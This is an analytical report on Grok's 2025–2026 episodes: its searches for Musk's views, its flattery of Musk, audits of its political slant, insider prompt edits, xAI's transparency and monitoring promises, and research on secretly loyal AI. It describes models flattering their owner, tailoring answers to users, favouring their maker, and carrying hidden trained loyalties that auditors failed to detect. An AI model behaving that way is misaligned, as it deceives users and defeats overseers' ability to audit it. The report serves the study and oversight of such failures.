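Grok often searched for Musk's views on contested subjects, but far from always. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports similar searches for questions on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but none when someone asked for the best type of mango. The news agency AFP, whose article SpaceDaily carried, found that in most cases Grok didn't cite Musk. When AFP asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, Grok looked at polls and then Musk's posts, which didn't mention the race. It still said that the Democratic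 candidate Zohran Mamdani's plan for a $30 minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision".

A small change in wording could greatly change Grok's response. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ignored the demand for a one-word answer, ran five searches and produced a table of arguments for both sides. The response could also vary without a change in wording. Another user asked the original question and got "Palestine" after Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's.

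Willison looked for an instruction that would explain all this and found none. Grok readily repeated its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. The prompt instructed Grok to look for sources representing "all parties/stakeholders" on controversial subjects, which is nearly the opposite of searching one man's posts. Willison's best guess was that the model could identify itself as Grok, built by xAI, and Musk as xAI's owner, so it searched for Musk's opinion when asked for one it didn't have. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this.

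xAI gave almost the same explanation on 15 July. When users asked Grok 4 what it thought, the company wrote, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion but that it was made by xAI, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". xAI added a line to the prompt, which Willison (2025) copied. It told Grok to base its answers on its own analysis and not on views that Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok had expressed.

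xAI's explanation fits the evidence well. It accounts for the difference between "you" and "one", and for the user whose Grok searched for its own past statements. An instruction to follow Musk would have produced the same searches much more consistently. But the explanation doesn't cover why the model tried to "align itself with the company". That could be a chance result of training, or during post-training xAI could have rewarded answers that agreed with Musk. Either would have made Grok inclined to consult him without appearing in the prompt.

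xAI treated the model as the source of the problem. Two days earlier, it had added a comment to the published prompt, saying that forming preferences from its developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promising "a fix to the underlying model". In the meantime, xAI used the new line to tell the model to act against this tendency. A business that used Grok 4 through the API with its own prompt would presumably not have had that protection.

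On 11 July, Grok 4's prompt contained no political bias toward Musk, but the model was searching for his opinions. By 15 July, xAI had added Musk's name to the prompt to try to stop the searches.

### The flattery of November 2025

In November, Grok began to praise Musk extravagantly. It called him "the single greatest person in modern history" and ranked him above Tom Cruise as a movie star, Joseph Stalin as a communist and Jesus Christ in morality, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. The Daily Beast describes a reply in which Grok said it would vaporize Slovakia to save Musk's brain. Many of the posts soon disappeared.

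On 20 November, Musk posted that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into "saying absurdly positive things about me" (MobileSyrup, 2025). Adversarial prompting means wording a request so that a model does something its developer wanted to prevent. Musk had given a similar explanation in July, when he called Grok "too compliant to user prompts".

Some of the requests probably do fit that description. A person who asks whether Musk would make a better communist than Stalin is looking for a funny answer, and once the first screenshots had spread, many users must have been competing for the most absurd one. But The Daily Beast reports that many of the prompts were open-ended and that Grok appeared to praise Musk without being asked to. Engadget noted that Musk hadn't explained how a straightforward question could be adversarial. His explanation also doesn't account for why Grok was so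 easy to push toward praising him.

A tester could have helped narrow down the cause by asking Grok the same questions about Musk, Jeff Bezos and a dozen other famous people, changing only the name. If Grok had praised all of them just as wildly, the problem would have been a general tendency to please whoever was asking. If it had praised only Musk that way, the cause would have been something specific to him in the training, the instructions or the posts that Grok retrieved.

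xAI had released Grok 4.1 on 17 November, three days before Musk's post, which is weak evidence that the praise came from a change in the model. New post-training could have made Grok more agreeable in general, which would have made a disposition to side with its owner more obvious. An unpublished instruction could have had the same effect. Musk didn't mention either possibility. The line added in July would not have prevented the praise, because it barred Grok from borrowing Musk's beliefs but did not cover Grok's opinions about him.

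### Later audits of Grok's political answers

Results from later tests of Grok's politics varied by subject. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models on 107 propositions from the Swedish election campaign. It scored their positions from about −2 to +2, and Grok's resembled the others' least, with an average correlation of 0.627. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok scored −0.459, while the other five averaged +0.827. All the models leaned toward support for deporting dual citizens, but Grok's score of +1.547 was more than twice the others' average. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found much smaller differences on some subjects. Grok 4.3, a 2026 model, closely resembled OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on the war in Ukraine and leaned only slightly less toward urgent action on climate change. It was more accommodating to pro-Israel requests and less accommodating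 to requests favoring immigration.

Grokipedia, Musk's online encyclopedia, shows the same tendencies. xAI launched the site in October 2025, and Grok writes its articles. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) reports that early studies found it framed further to the right than Wikipedia and less neutral on politicians. For instance, Wikipedia reports neutrally that Ohio's governor signed an abortion ban, while Grokipedia introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used several language models as judges, and Grok itself rated Grokipedia's content as less neutral than Wikipedia's. The study also found that the choice of judge materially affects such results.

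Timoneda's audit, the most careful of these studies, shows that Grok's political answers also depend on who is asking. Timoneda preregistered the design and ran 7,500 conversations with six systems in the summer of 2026. In each one, a scripted user revealed a randomly assigned political identity over several messages, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?", and then pressed twice for a direct answer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the answers from 0 to 10. Both come from xAI's competitors and were among the systems tested, but the main results held using either model's scores alone, and a human coder's scores for a sample of answers broadly agreed with theirs.

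Grok 4.3 declined to take a position on abortion in 85% of its answers. When it did take one, its answers averaged 4.05 for strongly liberal users and 0.07 for strongly conservative ones, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). GPT-5.5 also adapted to its users, but its averages were higher, at 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. Grok agreed strongly with the conservative users and moved about halfway toward the liberal ones, while GPT-5.5 did the reverse. Grok's averages are less certain than GPT-5.5's because they come from only 122 answers.

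Grok differed more clearly from the other systems on climate change. On a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, it scored 9.64 when the user had revealed nothing, but 6.78 with strong skeptics. Between 22% and 31% of its answers to skeptics took their side outright, describing the warming as mostly natural and the threat as exaggerated. The scores of four of the other systems barely changed with the user. Agreement with the user can't fully explain Grok's scores, because its answers to people who strongly accepted the science averaged 8.35, lower than its answers to people who had said nothing. Grok condemned Nazism completely every time, even to a user who sympathized with the Nazi period.

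Timoneda used Grok through the API, presumably without the system prompt that xAI gives the public bot. In the Times's tests a year earlier, Grok without a system prompt had looked much like its competitors. The questions and methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but if the contrast is real, some of the slant that xAI once added with a few sentences in the prompt is now in the model itself, and publishing the prompt would not reveal it.

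Timoneda also had Grok 3 conversations from February 2026 that used the same abortion script. Grok 3 accommodated both sides, scoring 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 still accommodated conservatives, but with strong liberals it stayed between 3.9 and 4.7. With refusals counted as 5, the overall average was 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3, so an auditor who looked only at the average would have seen almost no change. This comparison is less solid than the main experiment because Timoneda had not registered it in advance and used only one judge. It also doesn't show whether xAI intended the shift. Nobody can repeat the Grok 3 conversations, since that model is no longer available to query.

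## What xAI promised after May 2025 and what it delivered

In its statement of 15 May 2025 about the South Africa replies, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok around the clock. It kept the first promise for about six months, then left the published files unchanged for roughly another six. Outsiders have only xAI's word that it added the checks. Grok's offensive posts on 8 July suggest that the monitoring team either didn't exist yet or worked poorly.

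### The published prompts

xAI put the prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share files and where anyone can see how a public file has changed. A news report preserved in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, adds that xAI also promised a changelog, meaning a list of changes. According to Engadget, the public would be able to give feedback on every alteration. Few competitors did anything similar. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* describes xAI and Anthropic as two of the only major AI companies with public prompts.

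Publishing a prompt might deter an employee from making an unauthorized edit, but it can't prevent one. It deters only if the employee expects the public to see the edit, and xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand. If the public files had already existed on 14 May, the person who got around review at 3:15 AM would have changed the live prompt but not the public copy. Readers could have guessed that the copy was missing something, since Grok kept bringing up South Africa, but they couldn't have read the instruction.

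So the promise was poorly suited to the incident that prompted it. Publication works much better for changes a company makes openly, because outsiders can read the new lines and object to them.

### What the repository contains

The repository, grok-prompts, covers most of Grok's public products. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, lists prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the @grok bot and Grok Explain, a feature on X. It also lists text that xAI inserts before requests sent through the API, so a few lines from xAI may still come before a system prompt that a business customer writes.

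The files are templates that mix instructions with small pieces of code. Volcengine's *Grok 和 Claude 的 prompt 提示词学习* reproduces the first version of the Grok 3 assistant's file and warns that a reader has to replace the code before using the prompt. One line about search appears unless the "disable_search" setting is on. Another uses "tap" for an icon on a phone and "click" for it on a computer. These variations and two memory settings produce at least eight different prompts from one file. The differences are harmless here, but the file doesn't show which settings are on for a particular user.

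The name of that first file, which Volcengine also copied, contains the number 0330. If this is a date, the prompt was more than six weeks old when the public first saw it. The public history doesn't include its earlier versions, the February line, or the South Africa instruction.

xAI did not always update the repository when Grok changed:

| Date | Published files | Grok at the time |
|---|---|---|
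| 16 May 2025 | First files available | xAI has already restored the bot's earlier prompt |
| 6 or 7 July | The "politically incorrect" line appears | Musk has just announced an improved Grok |
| 7 July, about 11 PM Pacific | No sign of the retired instructions | The retired instructions enter the bot's prompt |
| 8 July | The "politically incorrect" line disappears | xAI has already stopped the bot's text replies |
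| 15 July | New lines for Grok 4 | xAI announces the same fixes on X |
| 2 September | Last update until at least 24 October | |
| Around the end of November | Last commit until at least 31 May 2026 | xAI released Grok 4.1 on 17 November |
| 7 April 2026 | No new commit | Date of Grok 4.20's model card |

The promise worked as intended on 15 July, when xAI announced its fixes for Grok 4's searches and pointed readers to GitHub for the details. Willison quoted the added sentences the same day, and noticed when xAI later appended the words "even when asked" to one of them.

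The record is weaker for the autumn. xAI's GitHub page shows no update to the prompts between 2 September and at least 24 October 2025. It also shows 25 open pull requests, which are edits that outsiders or employees have proposed and xAI has neither accepted nor closed. The number doesn't show whether xAI read any of them.

By 2026 the repository had fallen behind. On 31 May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks software projects, listed the last commit as six months old and rated the maintainers' responsiveness "Inactive". The page also calls the repository "actively updated", but that phrase is part of a general description and is weaker evidence than the commit date. xAI had released a new model during those months, according to the date on its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026).

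Grok 4.20 probably had a new prompt that xAI could have published. *System Prompts Leaks*, a collection of prompts that users have extracted from chatbots, includes prompts for "Grok 4.2", apparently the same model, with instructions for several personalities. Extracted prompts can contain errors, but a new model with new personalities almost certainly needed some new text. Anyone who consulted the official repository that spring was probably reading instructions for an older Grok.

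### Why a published file proves little about the running bot

Events in July tested the first promise within eight weeks. People outside xAI could see its deliberate change almost at once. Quiroz-Gutierrez published an article about the new lines at 7:53 AM Pacific time on 8 July, more than seven hours before xAI switched the bot off. By then, Hansen of CivAI had already compared them with the version from two months earlier. But the retired instructions were also live, in code that nobody outside xAI could see.

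The public file may have misled people, because it contained one suspicious line that they could blame. After xAI's statement, Willison pointed out that the prompts the company blamed weren't in the repository. That November, the Future of Life Institute described the repository as holding the "full text" of Grok's prompts, which overstated what it contained.

When a company publishes a prompt on GitHub, readers have to trust that the live system uses that text and adds no other instructions, because the file itself is not evidence of either. If xAI's account is right, the bot was using the published text on 8 July but also had other instructions.

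Readers can ask Grok to repeat its instructions and compare the answer with the published file, as Willison did with Grok 4. A match is reassuring only for that conversation, because the code may add text for other users or subjects.

Publication also makes this check less reliable, because Grok can search the web, find the published file and repeat it. In July 2025, Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* relayed a report that Grok 4 Heavy, a version of Grok 4 that cost $300 a month, replied "Unable to show system prompt" when a user asked for its prompt. Another user then got it to produce something that looked like a prompt. Willison first suspected that xAI was hiding the text, then thought that the screen might have failed to display it. He also considered whether Grok 4 Heavy had searched for the ordinary Grok 4 prompt and repeated that. He concluded that nobody outside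 xAI could tell for sure.

Another check is to give the published prompt to the same model through the API and compare its answers with the live bot's. On 8 July this would probably have shown that something was missing from the file, because the retired lines changed the bot's answers so much, but it couldn't have shown what. A subtler addition, such as February's instruction to ignore certain sources, might not have stood out from the ordinary variation between answers.

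Willison wanted xAI to make the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. He called the manual process "clearly not adequate for the job". Automatic updates would have kept the files current in 2026, and they would have exposed an edit like the one in May within minutes if it was made in the prompt file itself. They would not have exposed the retired instructions, which came from other code. To expose those, xAI would have to publish the complete text given to the model, with users' posts removed. Readers would still have to trust the company's copy unless xAI also provided attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of what is running.

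### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Anthropic has published prompts for longer than xAI and has kept its archive more current. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic began in August 2024 with the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps and committed to logging changes. Willison (2026) found that the archive went back to July 2024 and already included the prompt for Opus 4.7, released only days before, on 16 April 2026. He turned the archive into a change history to compare the versions line by line.

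Anthropic's archive has gaps too. It doesn't cover the API, and Willison reported in 2025 that it left out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. Those descriptions are also instructions that can affect when a model searches and what it does with the results. The February line in Grok's prompt was an instruction of this kind. Readers also have no proof that the live system uses only the published text.

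As of November 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published the system prompts for their leading models, according to the Future of Life Institute. People who want to read them depend on extracted copies. One collection of extracted prompts has 37,700 stars on GitHub, according to Trendshift, about nine times as many as xAI's repository had by the end of May 2026. The collection covers ChatGPT and Gemini, but also Grok and Claude, whose developers publish prompts themselves, so official publication hasn't stopped people from extracting them.

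xAI was therefore more open than OpenAI in 2025, even with the July instructions missing from its files. By the middle of 2026 that lead had shrunk, because an outdated prompt tells readers little about the current product. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), based on evidence up to 3 June, praises Anthropic for publishing its prompts and lists no progress of any kind for xAI. It gives Anthropic a B+ for sharing information, OpenAI a B− and xAI a D. Prompt transparency is only one of ten indicators behind those grades, so the D isn't a verdict on the repository alone.

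### Checks on employees' changes

Of the three promises, only the second, mandatory review, could have prevented another edit like the one in May. It stops an employee acting alone if it can't be bypassed, but it doesn't stop two people who agree on a bad edit or an employee who approves whatever the owner wants.

xAI gave very little detail. The news report in the AI Incident Database quotes its phrase "additional checks and measures", which could mean anything from a technical block to a reminder by email. To make the promise testable, xAI could have described who was able to override the review, or let an outside auditor try to change the prompt alone.

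The public repository's history shows when xAI posted a file, but not who at the company approved the change.

xAI did not blame an unauthorized edit for the July replies or for Grok's flattery of Musk in November. That is consistent with checks that worked. But it is weak evidence, because a company wouldn't expect many such edits in half a year even without new checks, and outsiders would hear only about the ones with conspicuous effects. July also showed how much the promise would leave out if xAI didn't apply the new checks to upstream code.

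### Monitoring and the 16 hours

xAI presented the monitoring team as a backup for incidents that its automated systems missed. Such a team cannot prevent a bad change, but it can shorten the time the change stays live by noticing it and stopping the bot.

According to the July statement quoted by Engadget, staff saw bad replies in the "morning" after the 11 PM update. If that means between 6 AM and noon, nobody at xAI noticed for 7 to 13 hours, and the bot then kept posting for another 3 to 9 hours.

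There may be an innocent explanation for the first delay. Most of the replies that reporters documented date from the daytime, and Grok may have produced few hateful ones while Americans slept. An employee reading random replies would also have been unlikely to find one quickly. If one reply in 10,000 was hateful and the employee read 200 an hour, finding the first would take 50 hours on average. A night shift is therefore useful only if software flags suspicious replies or users can send it complaints.

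A program that counted how often Grok's replies mentioned Hitler, and raised an alarm when the number jumped, would have been easy to write. The same program could also have caught the sudden rise in replies about South Africa in May. xAI may have had something like this, but if so, either the alarm didn't sound or nobody acted on it until morning.

The second delay is harder to excuse because xAI already knew about the replies. The company wrote that its staff "immediately began investigating", but they could have switched off the text replies first and then run their tests on saved threads. Perhaps the people who saw the replies lacked the authority to stop a product that Musk had promoted four days earlier. They may also have been unsure whether the replies were a fault. xAI had just told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, so a provocative reply could have looked intended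 until Grok praised Hitler.

The promise was less than eight weeks old at the time, and xAI may still have been hiring. But xAI's later record isn't much better. In August 2025 it wrote that it was "observing and rapidly responding" to risks in Grok's public conversations. That November, Grok's French post about Auschwitz was still online two days after it appeared. A monitoring team that worked in French should have found it sooner, and even an English-only team could have learned of it from the complaints.

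### The repairs after July

xAI added three remedies on 11 July. It said that it had removed the retired code, "refactored the entire system" and would publish the bot's new system prompt on GitHub.

Removing the code is the most convincing of the three remedies. An update can't bring back instructions that no longer exist, so this fault should not recur. Removing it does not address any other old instructions in xAI's software, and xAI did not say whether it had looked for them.

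Refactoring software means reorganizing its code, usually without changing what the program does. It can make hidden text easier to find, for example by having a single file assemble the whole prompt, but it can also introduce new faults because engineers have to move many parts at once. Just over three days after shutting the bot down, xAI announced that it had refactored the "entire system", so either the system was fairly small or the company rebuilt it very quickly.

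Publishing the new prompt was the remedy outsiders could see, but it gave them little evidence that xAI had removed the three lines it blamed. Those lines had also been missing from the public file on 8 July.

### xAI's later written commitments

None of the May promises appears in the safety frameworks that xAI has published since. The first framework came out on 20 August 2025, three months after the promises and six weeks after the antisemitic replies. It lists four kinds of information that xAI "may publish", including test results and surveys of its employees, but not system prompts. As evidence of transparency, xAI cites people's ability to talk to Grok on X and comment on its answers, which lets the public see Grok's behavior but not the instructions behind it.

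In December, xAI (2025) issued a new version of the framework to comply with a California law on advanced AI. The new version requires "risk owners", employees responsible for particular risks, to periodically audit whether the company follows the framework. It also lists real-time alerts and monitoring public comments on X as ways to detect critical incidents. This is the closest xAI came to writing down its third promise, but it doesn't mention a team on duty around the clock. The framework is also mainly about catastrophes, which the California law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and a political line in a chatbot's prompt is very unlikely to cause harm on that scale.

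The next version (xAI, 2026), which took effect on 30 June 2026, lists "insider threats" among the dangers that xAI's security measures should address. Those measures include giving employees only the access they need and reviewing that access regularly. If xAI applied them to the prompt, fewer people could change it. But xAI describes them as protection against the theft of its models and users' data, and an employee's edit to the prompt is not theft. This version also omits the section on public transparency that appeared in the two earlier versions.

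All three frameworks list system prompts among Grok's safeguards, because the prompt includes instructions to refuse dangerous requests. An employee who can edit the prompt can weaken a safeguard, yet none of the frameworks requires a second person to approve an edit. The June version lists events that may lead xAI to retest a model, such as the release of an updated model or a serious incident. A prompt change is not on the list, though xAI could treat one as a reason to reconsider whether the risks are still acceptable.

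The company's written commitments may also be weak. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called xAI's risk thresholds "effectively non-binding", because no procedure connected a breach to a decision about release. They gathered their evidence before the June framework, in which xAI promises to go ahead with a model only if xAI itself judges the risks acceptable.

European rules come closer to the first promise than any of xAI's own documents do. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which xAI cites in the June framework, asks developers to include the system prompt in a report on each model. That report goes to the European Commission's AI Office, so the regulator may see a prompt that xAI no longer publishes. The report would not show any later edits to the prompt.

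## What the episodes share and where they differ

The table compares the episodes of February, May and July 2025 with xAI's deliberate political edits that summer. "xAI:" marks claims whose only source is the company. These claims come from Babuschkin's posts, quoted by Nolan, and from statements quoted in Platformer and Engadget.

| Episode | Layer changed | Who made the change | Authorized? | Review | Who noticed first | How long it lasted | Still unverified |
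|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Prompt text about search results | xAI: an employee who came from OpenAI | Unclear, since xAI cited no rule | xAI: the employee asked nobody. Reports differ on whether a reviewer missed the line | Users who read the instruction | Six days at most | The employee's motive, and whether Musk was involved |
| May | System prompt of the @grok bot | xAI named nobody | xAI: no | xAI: someone circumvented it | Users and a reporter who saw the replies | About a day at most | The author, the wording, the motive and the way around review |
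| July | Upstream code that added retired lines to the bot's prompt | xAI named nobody | Probably, but xAI did not say | xAI did not mention code review | Unclear. xAI: staff saw bad replies on the morning of 8 July | xAI: 16 hours | How much the published prompt and the model contributed |
| Deliberate edits, July | System prompts of the bot and the chat assistant | xAI, which published the lines | Nothing suggests otherwise | Unknown | Users who read the published prompt | A day or two in the bot's prompt, then again from 15 July | Who wrote the lines, and whether Musk asked for them |

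No outsider has confirmed who made any of the three changes. The Decoder later wrote that "a staffer unilaterally" added the text about South Africa in May, but that goes further than xAI's statement.

In every episode, new text reached the model and Grok's public behavior changed, apparently without retraining. The episodes support three claims about insider changes, though the evidence is uneven. First, one person with access can alter a widely used model's behavior without retraining it. Second, review restrains only people who answer to the reviewers, so it doesn't bind an owner. Third, outsiders noticed the known cases because the effects were crude or the instruction was visible, so those cases are weak evidence about subtle changes.

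### What one person can do

There is strong evidence that editing a prompt can change a model's behavior. Babuschkin confirmed that an edit did so in the February episode, and the Times later changed Grok's political answers by swapping one old prompt for another.

The evidence that one person can change Grok's prompt alone is weaker. It consists of Babuschkin's account of February and xAI's promise in May that employees would no longer be able to modify the prompt without review. If a reviewer approved the February line without thinking about it, two people were involved. Several colleagues could also have made the May edit together. Still, xAI's admission that employees could bypass review is fairly believable, because the company had no reason to invent a weakness that made it look careless.

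An insider who changes a chatbot's behavior may not get the result they want. Whoever wrote the South Africa instruction presumably didn't want Grok to bring up the subject in answers about baseball.

The February line worked much better. It named two people and one accusation and specified how to handle sources that made the accusation, so the model didn't have to interpret a vague request to be skeptical or unafraid. An insider with a narrow aim may therefore have more control than one who wants to change a chatbot's whole outlook, and a narrow edit is also harder to notice.

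Users usually can't tell when someone has edited a system prompt. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of how users view system prompts, notes that several parties can change a prompt at any time without users seeing it, and gives xAI's changes to the "Ask Grok" prompt over one week as an example. The study also warns that users may mistake a prompt's effect for a fixed trait of the model.

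### The owner's position outside review

Code review works because a reviewer can block a change. If an engineer at xAI proposed a line telling Grok to play down criticism of SpaceX's rockets and the reviewer rejected it, the engineer would have to drop the idea or persuade a manager.

Now suppose the owner wants the line. If the reviewer objects, the owner can find another reviewer, approve the change himself or rewrite the rule. The repository would then show that two people had reviewed and authorized the change under the company's own procedure, but users would get the same slanted answers.

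Even if xAI has fully kept its May promise, the new checks protect the owner's control of Grok from his employees without protecting users from the owner.

This conclusion is inferred mostly from how companies work. There is no known case from 2025 in which a reviewer at xAI objected to a change and Musk overruled them. The closest evidence is his promise to fix one of Grok's answers "by morning", and the answer did later change. That shows how quickly the company could act on his wishes, but not whether anyone reviewed the change. There is no direct evidence that he ordered the edits of February or May.

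Review can also fail when the owner gives no order. Mowshowitz suggested that the February employee might have been guessing what Musk wanted. A reviewer who makes the same guess may approve a line that favors the owner, or may be reluctant to reject it. Review is likely to be weakest for changes that flatter the person in charge, even when an ordinary engineer proposes them.

An owner still faces other limits. Employees can refuse, resign or talk to a reporter, customers can leave, and prosecutors can investigate, as they have in France. These limits are slower than code review, and most work only after someone has found out about the change.

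It also matters whether an owner is open about his influence. Jeremy Blackburn, a computing professor at Binghamton University, told Czopek that "all models are 'aligned' to some set of ideals or preferences". At a private company, the owner usually makes the final decision on them. An owner who announces his choices instead of hiding them gives users a chance to discount Grok's answers or use another chatbot.

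### Why the known cases say little about subtle changes

The May and July episodes were hard for outsiders to miss. The February instruction had a much less noticeable effect, and users caught it because they could read its text.

The known cases reveal little about how many subtle edits there may have been, as an invented example shows. Suppose outsiders notice nine out of ten crude edits but only one in 20 subtle ones. If insiders made 20 subtle edits in a year, there would be about a 36% chance that nobody outside noticed any of them, and the public record would look the same as if there had been none. This isn't evidence that such edits exist, but their absence from the record isn't reassuring.

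In April 2025, reporters noticed that Grok was giving softer answers about Musk, but they couldn't establish whether the shift came from the prompt, training, search results or chance. This suggests that outsiders may notice a subtle change to Grok's behavior without being able to identify its cause.

In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett tested hidden edits more directly. They prompted models to believe a conspiracy theory, such as the claim that Barack Obama planted a spy in Trump's 2016 campaign, and to let the belief guide their answers without mentioning it. They then asked general political questions and used a statistical test to compare the answers with those from a neutral prompt. The test flagged all 62 edited prompts for GPT-4o and 61 of 62 for Claude Sonnet 4, with one false alarm among the 38 unedited prompts for each model.

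These results show that a statistical test can detect a slant that the model has instructions not to mention. But the test needs answers from before the edit on a related subject, and in April nobody seems to have had a large set of Grok's earlier answers about misinformation. The test also can't identify who made a change or why, and a routine update could trigger it.

### Objections to the argument

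Editing the prompt is the most superficial change an insider can make and the easiest to undo. Secretly retraining the model would do more lasting damage, but the February and May cases don't show that anyone could do it.

The ease of reversing these edits is a good reason not to describe those episodes as a takeover of the model. But an edit does harm while it is live, and deleting it doesn't correct what people have already read. An insider who wanted to influence an election could add a line to the prompt two days before the vote and remove it when the polls closed. Easy reversal would then help the insider, because outsiders would have no live prompt left to examine.

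A second objection is that public exposure worked. All three episodes ended within days, and few companies correct their mistakes that fast. Max Read, quoted in Platformer, argued that the May episode had another benefit, because clumsy attempts to control an AI teach people to be as suspicious of it as they are of a newspaper or a cable channel.

Exposure limited the damage in these cases, but nobody can count the edits that were never exposed. Platformer expected later interventions to become "more subtle, relevant, and personalized", and an edit that affected only certain users would leave fewer public examples to compare. Exposure also works only if the company wants to change course or feels it has to. After Quiroz-Gutierrez and others reported on the deliberate July edits, xAI removed the best-known line from the bot's prompt, but its owner wanted the instruction, and the company put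 it back a week later.

The episodes may also show a lot about xAI and little about chatbots in general. The company worked fast and often patched embarrassing answers within days. Its owner complained about individual answers in public, and according to Platformer, the company had missed its own deadline for publishing a finished safety framework. A more careful company might have caught all three changes before release.

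Other developers also make quick changes that users can't see. Platformer notes that ChatGPT became excessively flattering in April 2025 after an unannounced update by OpenAI. It also cites Drew Breunig, who reviewed a 17,000-word system prompt for Anthropic's Claude and found many "hotfixes", short passages that seemed to address problems discovered after release. One stated that Trump was president, because the model's training data ended before his second term began. These examples don't show that employees at those companies bypass review or that owners use such changes to protect themselves.

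xAI's culture probably explains much of the frequency of the episodes and their connection to Musk's opinions, while the speed and reach of a prompt edit come from the technology. Three episodes at one company are too few to estimate how often such things happen in the industry. Grok may also look worse because it is easier to watch. It answers in public and readily repeated its prompt, and reporters pay close attention to Musk. A similar edit to a private chatbot with a less famous owner could have stayed out of the news.

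### Hidden loyalties

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organization Forethought, describes a far more serious form of insider control. It argues that advanced AI could let a small group seize power, because AI systems could replace many of the people whose cooperation a coup now requires. In one route it describes, insiders build systems that are secretly loyal to them.

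Kwon and colleagues (2026) developed this idea into a research program in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of the paper, says a model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests without operators, auditors or users knowing. The actor could be a state, a company or an executive. The loyalty can be narrow, as when the model inserts one particular flaw into software when it sees a password, or broad, as when it looks for chances to help the actor in every conversation and decides how.

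The February line meets part of this definition. An employee deliberately added an instruction that protected Musk and Trump, and xAI didn't announce it. But the loyalty was in the prompt, where users could find it, and it disappeared when xAI deleted the line. The instructions xAI published in July were open. Kwon and colleagues think that public scrutiny, market pressure and governance may be able to deal with open loyalties, but that secret ones also need technical defenses.

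The paper uses a different example from Grok, Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions in July 2025. Its summary says that the searches illustrate undisclosed favoritism in a deployed system "whether deliberate or not". The example is useful because the favoritism came from the model, with no instruction in the prompt. But an unintended habit isn't a secret loyalty by the paper's definition, and Willison's best guess and xAI's explanation were both that nobody had intended this one. The searches also appeared on users' screens. The abstract describes a deployed model that "systematically" consulted one person's views. If this means Grok 4, it is too strong, because AFP found that Grok didn't cite Musk in most cases.

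*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay from the same debate, sets three conditions for a catastrophe. An attacker must be able to train the intended loyalty into the model, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must be capable enough and widely enough deployed to do serious harm. The Grok episodes provide little evidence on any of these conditions.

No one has shown that xAI or an employee trained a hidden loyalty into Grok. Evidence that this is possible comes from experiments on other models. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes work by Lamerton and Roger (2026), who trained small Qwen models to favor a particular actor under certain conditions. Auditors who could only question the models failed to distinguish them from ordinary ones. Asking directly never revealed the loyalty, even after the auditors had learned its general form. The crude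 results of xAI's prompt edits don't contradict these findings. According to the essay, trained loyalties in two sets of experiments stayed within their intended limits, while the South Africa instruction affected Grok's answers on every subject.

Nor did Grok's behavior provide a test of concealment. The model repeated its instructions when users asked and displayed its searches for Musk's posts.

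The essay's last condition depends mainly on future abilities. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* places the danger point at when AI matches human experts in AI research, because a secretly loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to the models it helps build. An episode in which a chatbot insults politicians has no bearing on whether AI can do this. The US military's later use of Grok makes the question of deployment less hypothetical, but it doesn't make a hidden loyalty more likely.

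The episodes do support the assumptions about who could carry out an attack. Forethought counts company employees among the possible attackers, and the essay's main concern is company leaders and states. According to the essay, senior executives are especially well placed because they have access to training systems and can bypass security rules. At xAI, someone got around review to make a much simpler change, and the company never publicly identified the person. If the owner had wanted a change, review could not have stopped him. However, retraining takes more work than a prompt edit and leaves more traces inside the company, so a person who could add a line to a prompt without review at 3:15 AM couldn't necessarily alter a training run the same way.

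*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) provides the best evidence of a slant in Grok that ordinary users would miss. Finke and Casper tested whether models play down bad news about the companies that made them. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories, using 25 differently worded requests, and scored how favorable each answer was. On their scale, 0 means no favoritism, and 1 means that a model was always entirely favorable to its own company and entirely unfavorable to the others.

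xAI's models scored 0.15. That is a modest average, but Finke and Casper point out that no usable model could come close to 1. One of the stories was a blog post about Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions. When the researchers asked Grok 4.3 how a reader should change their dealings with xAI, it answered "No changes needed" and called the searches a "transient reasoning quirk". They chose this example because it was unusually favorable, so it isn't a typical answer.

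The same study found strong evidence of favoritism in models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI too, which weakens any claim that Grok is a special case. It found none in models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. A shared cause in ordinary training is therefore at least as plausible as a plan by Musk. For instance, a model may have learned its maker's account of a controversy. But the results for the last three companies suggest that developers can avoid the problem, or that it doesn't arise everywhere.

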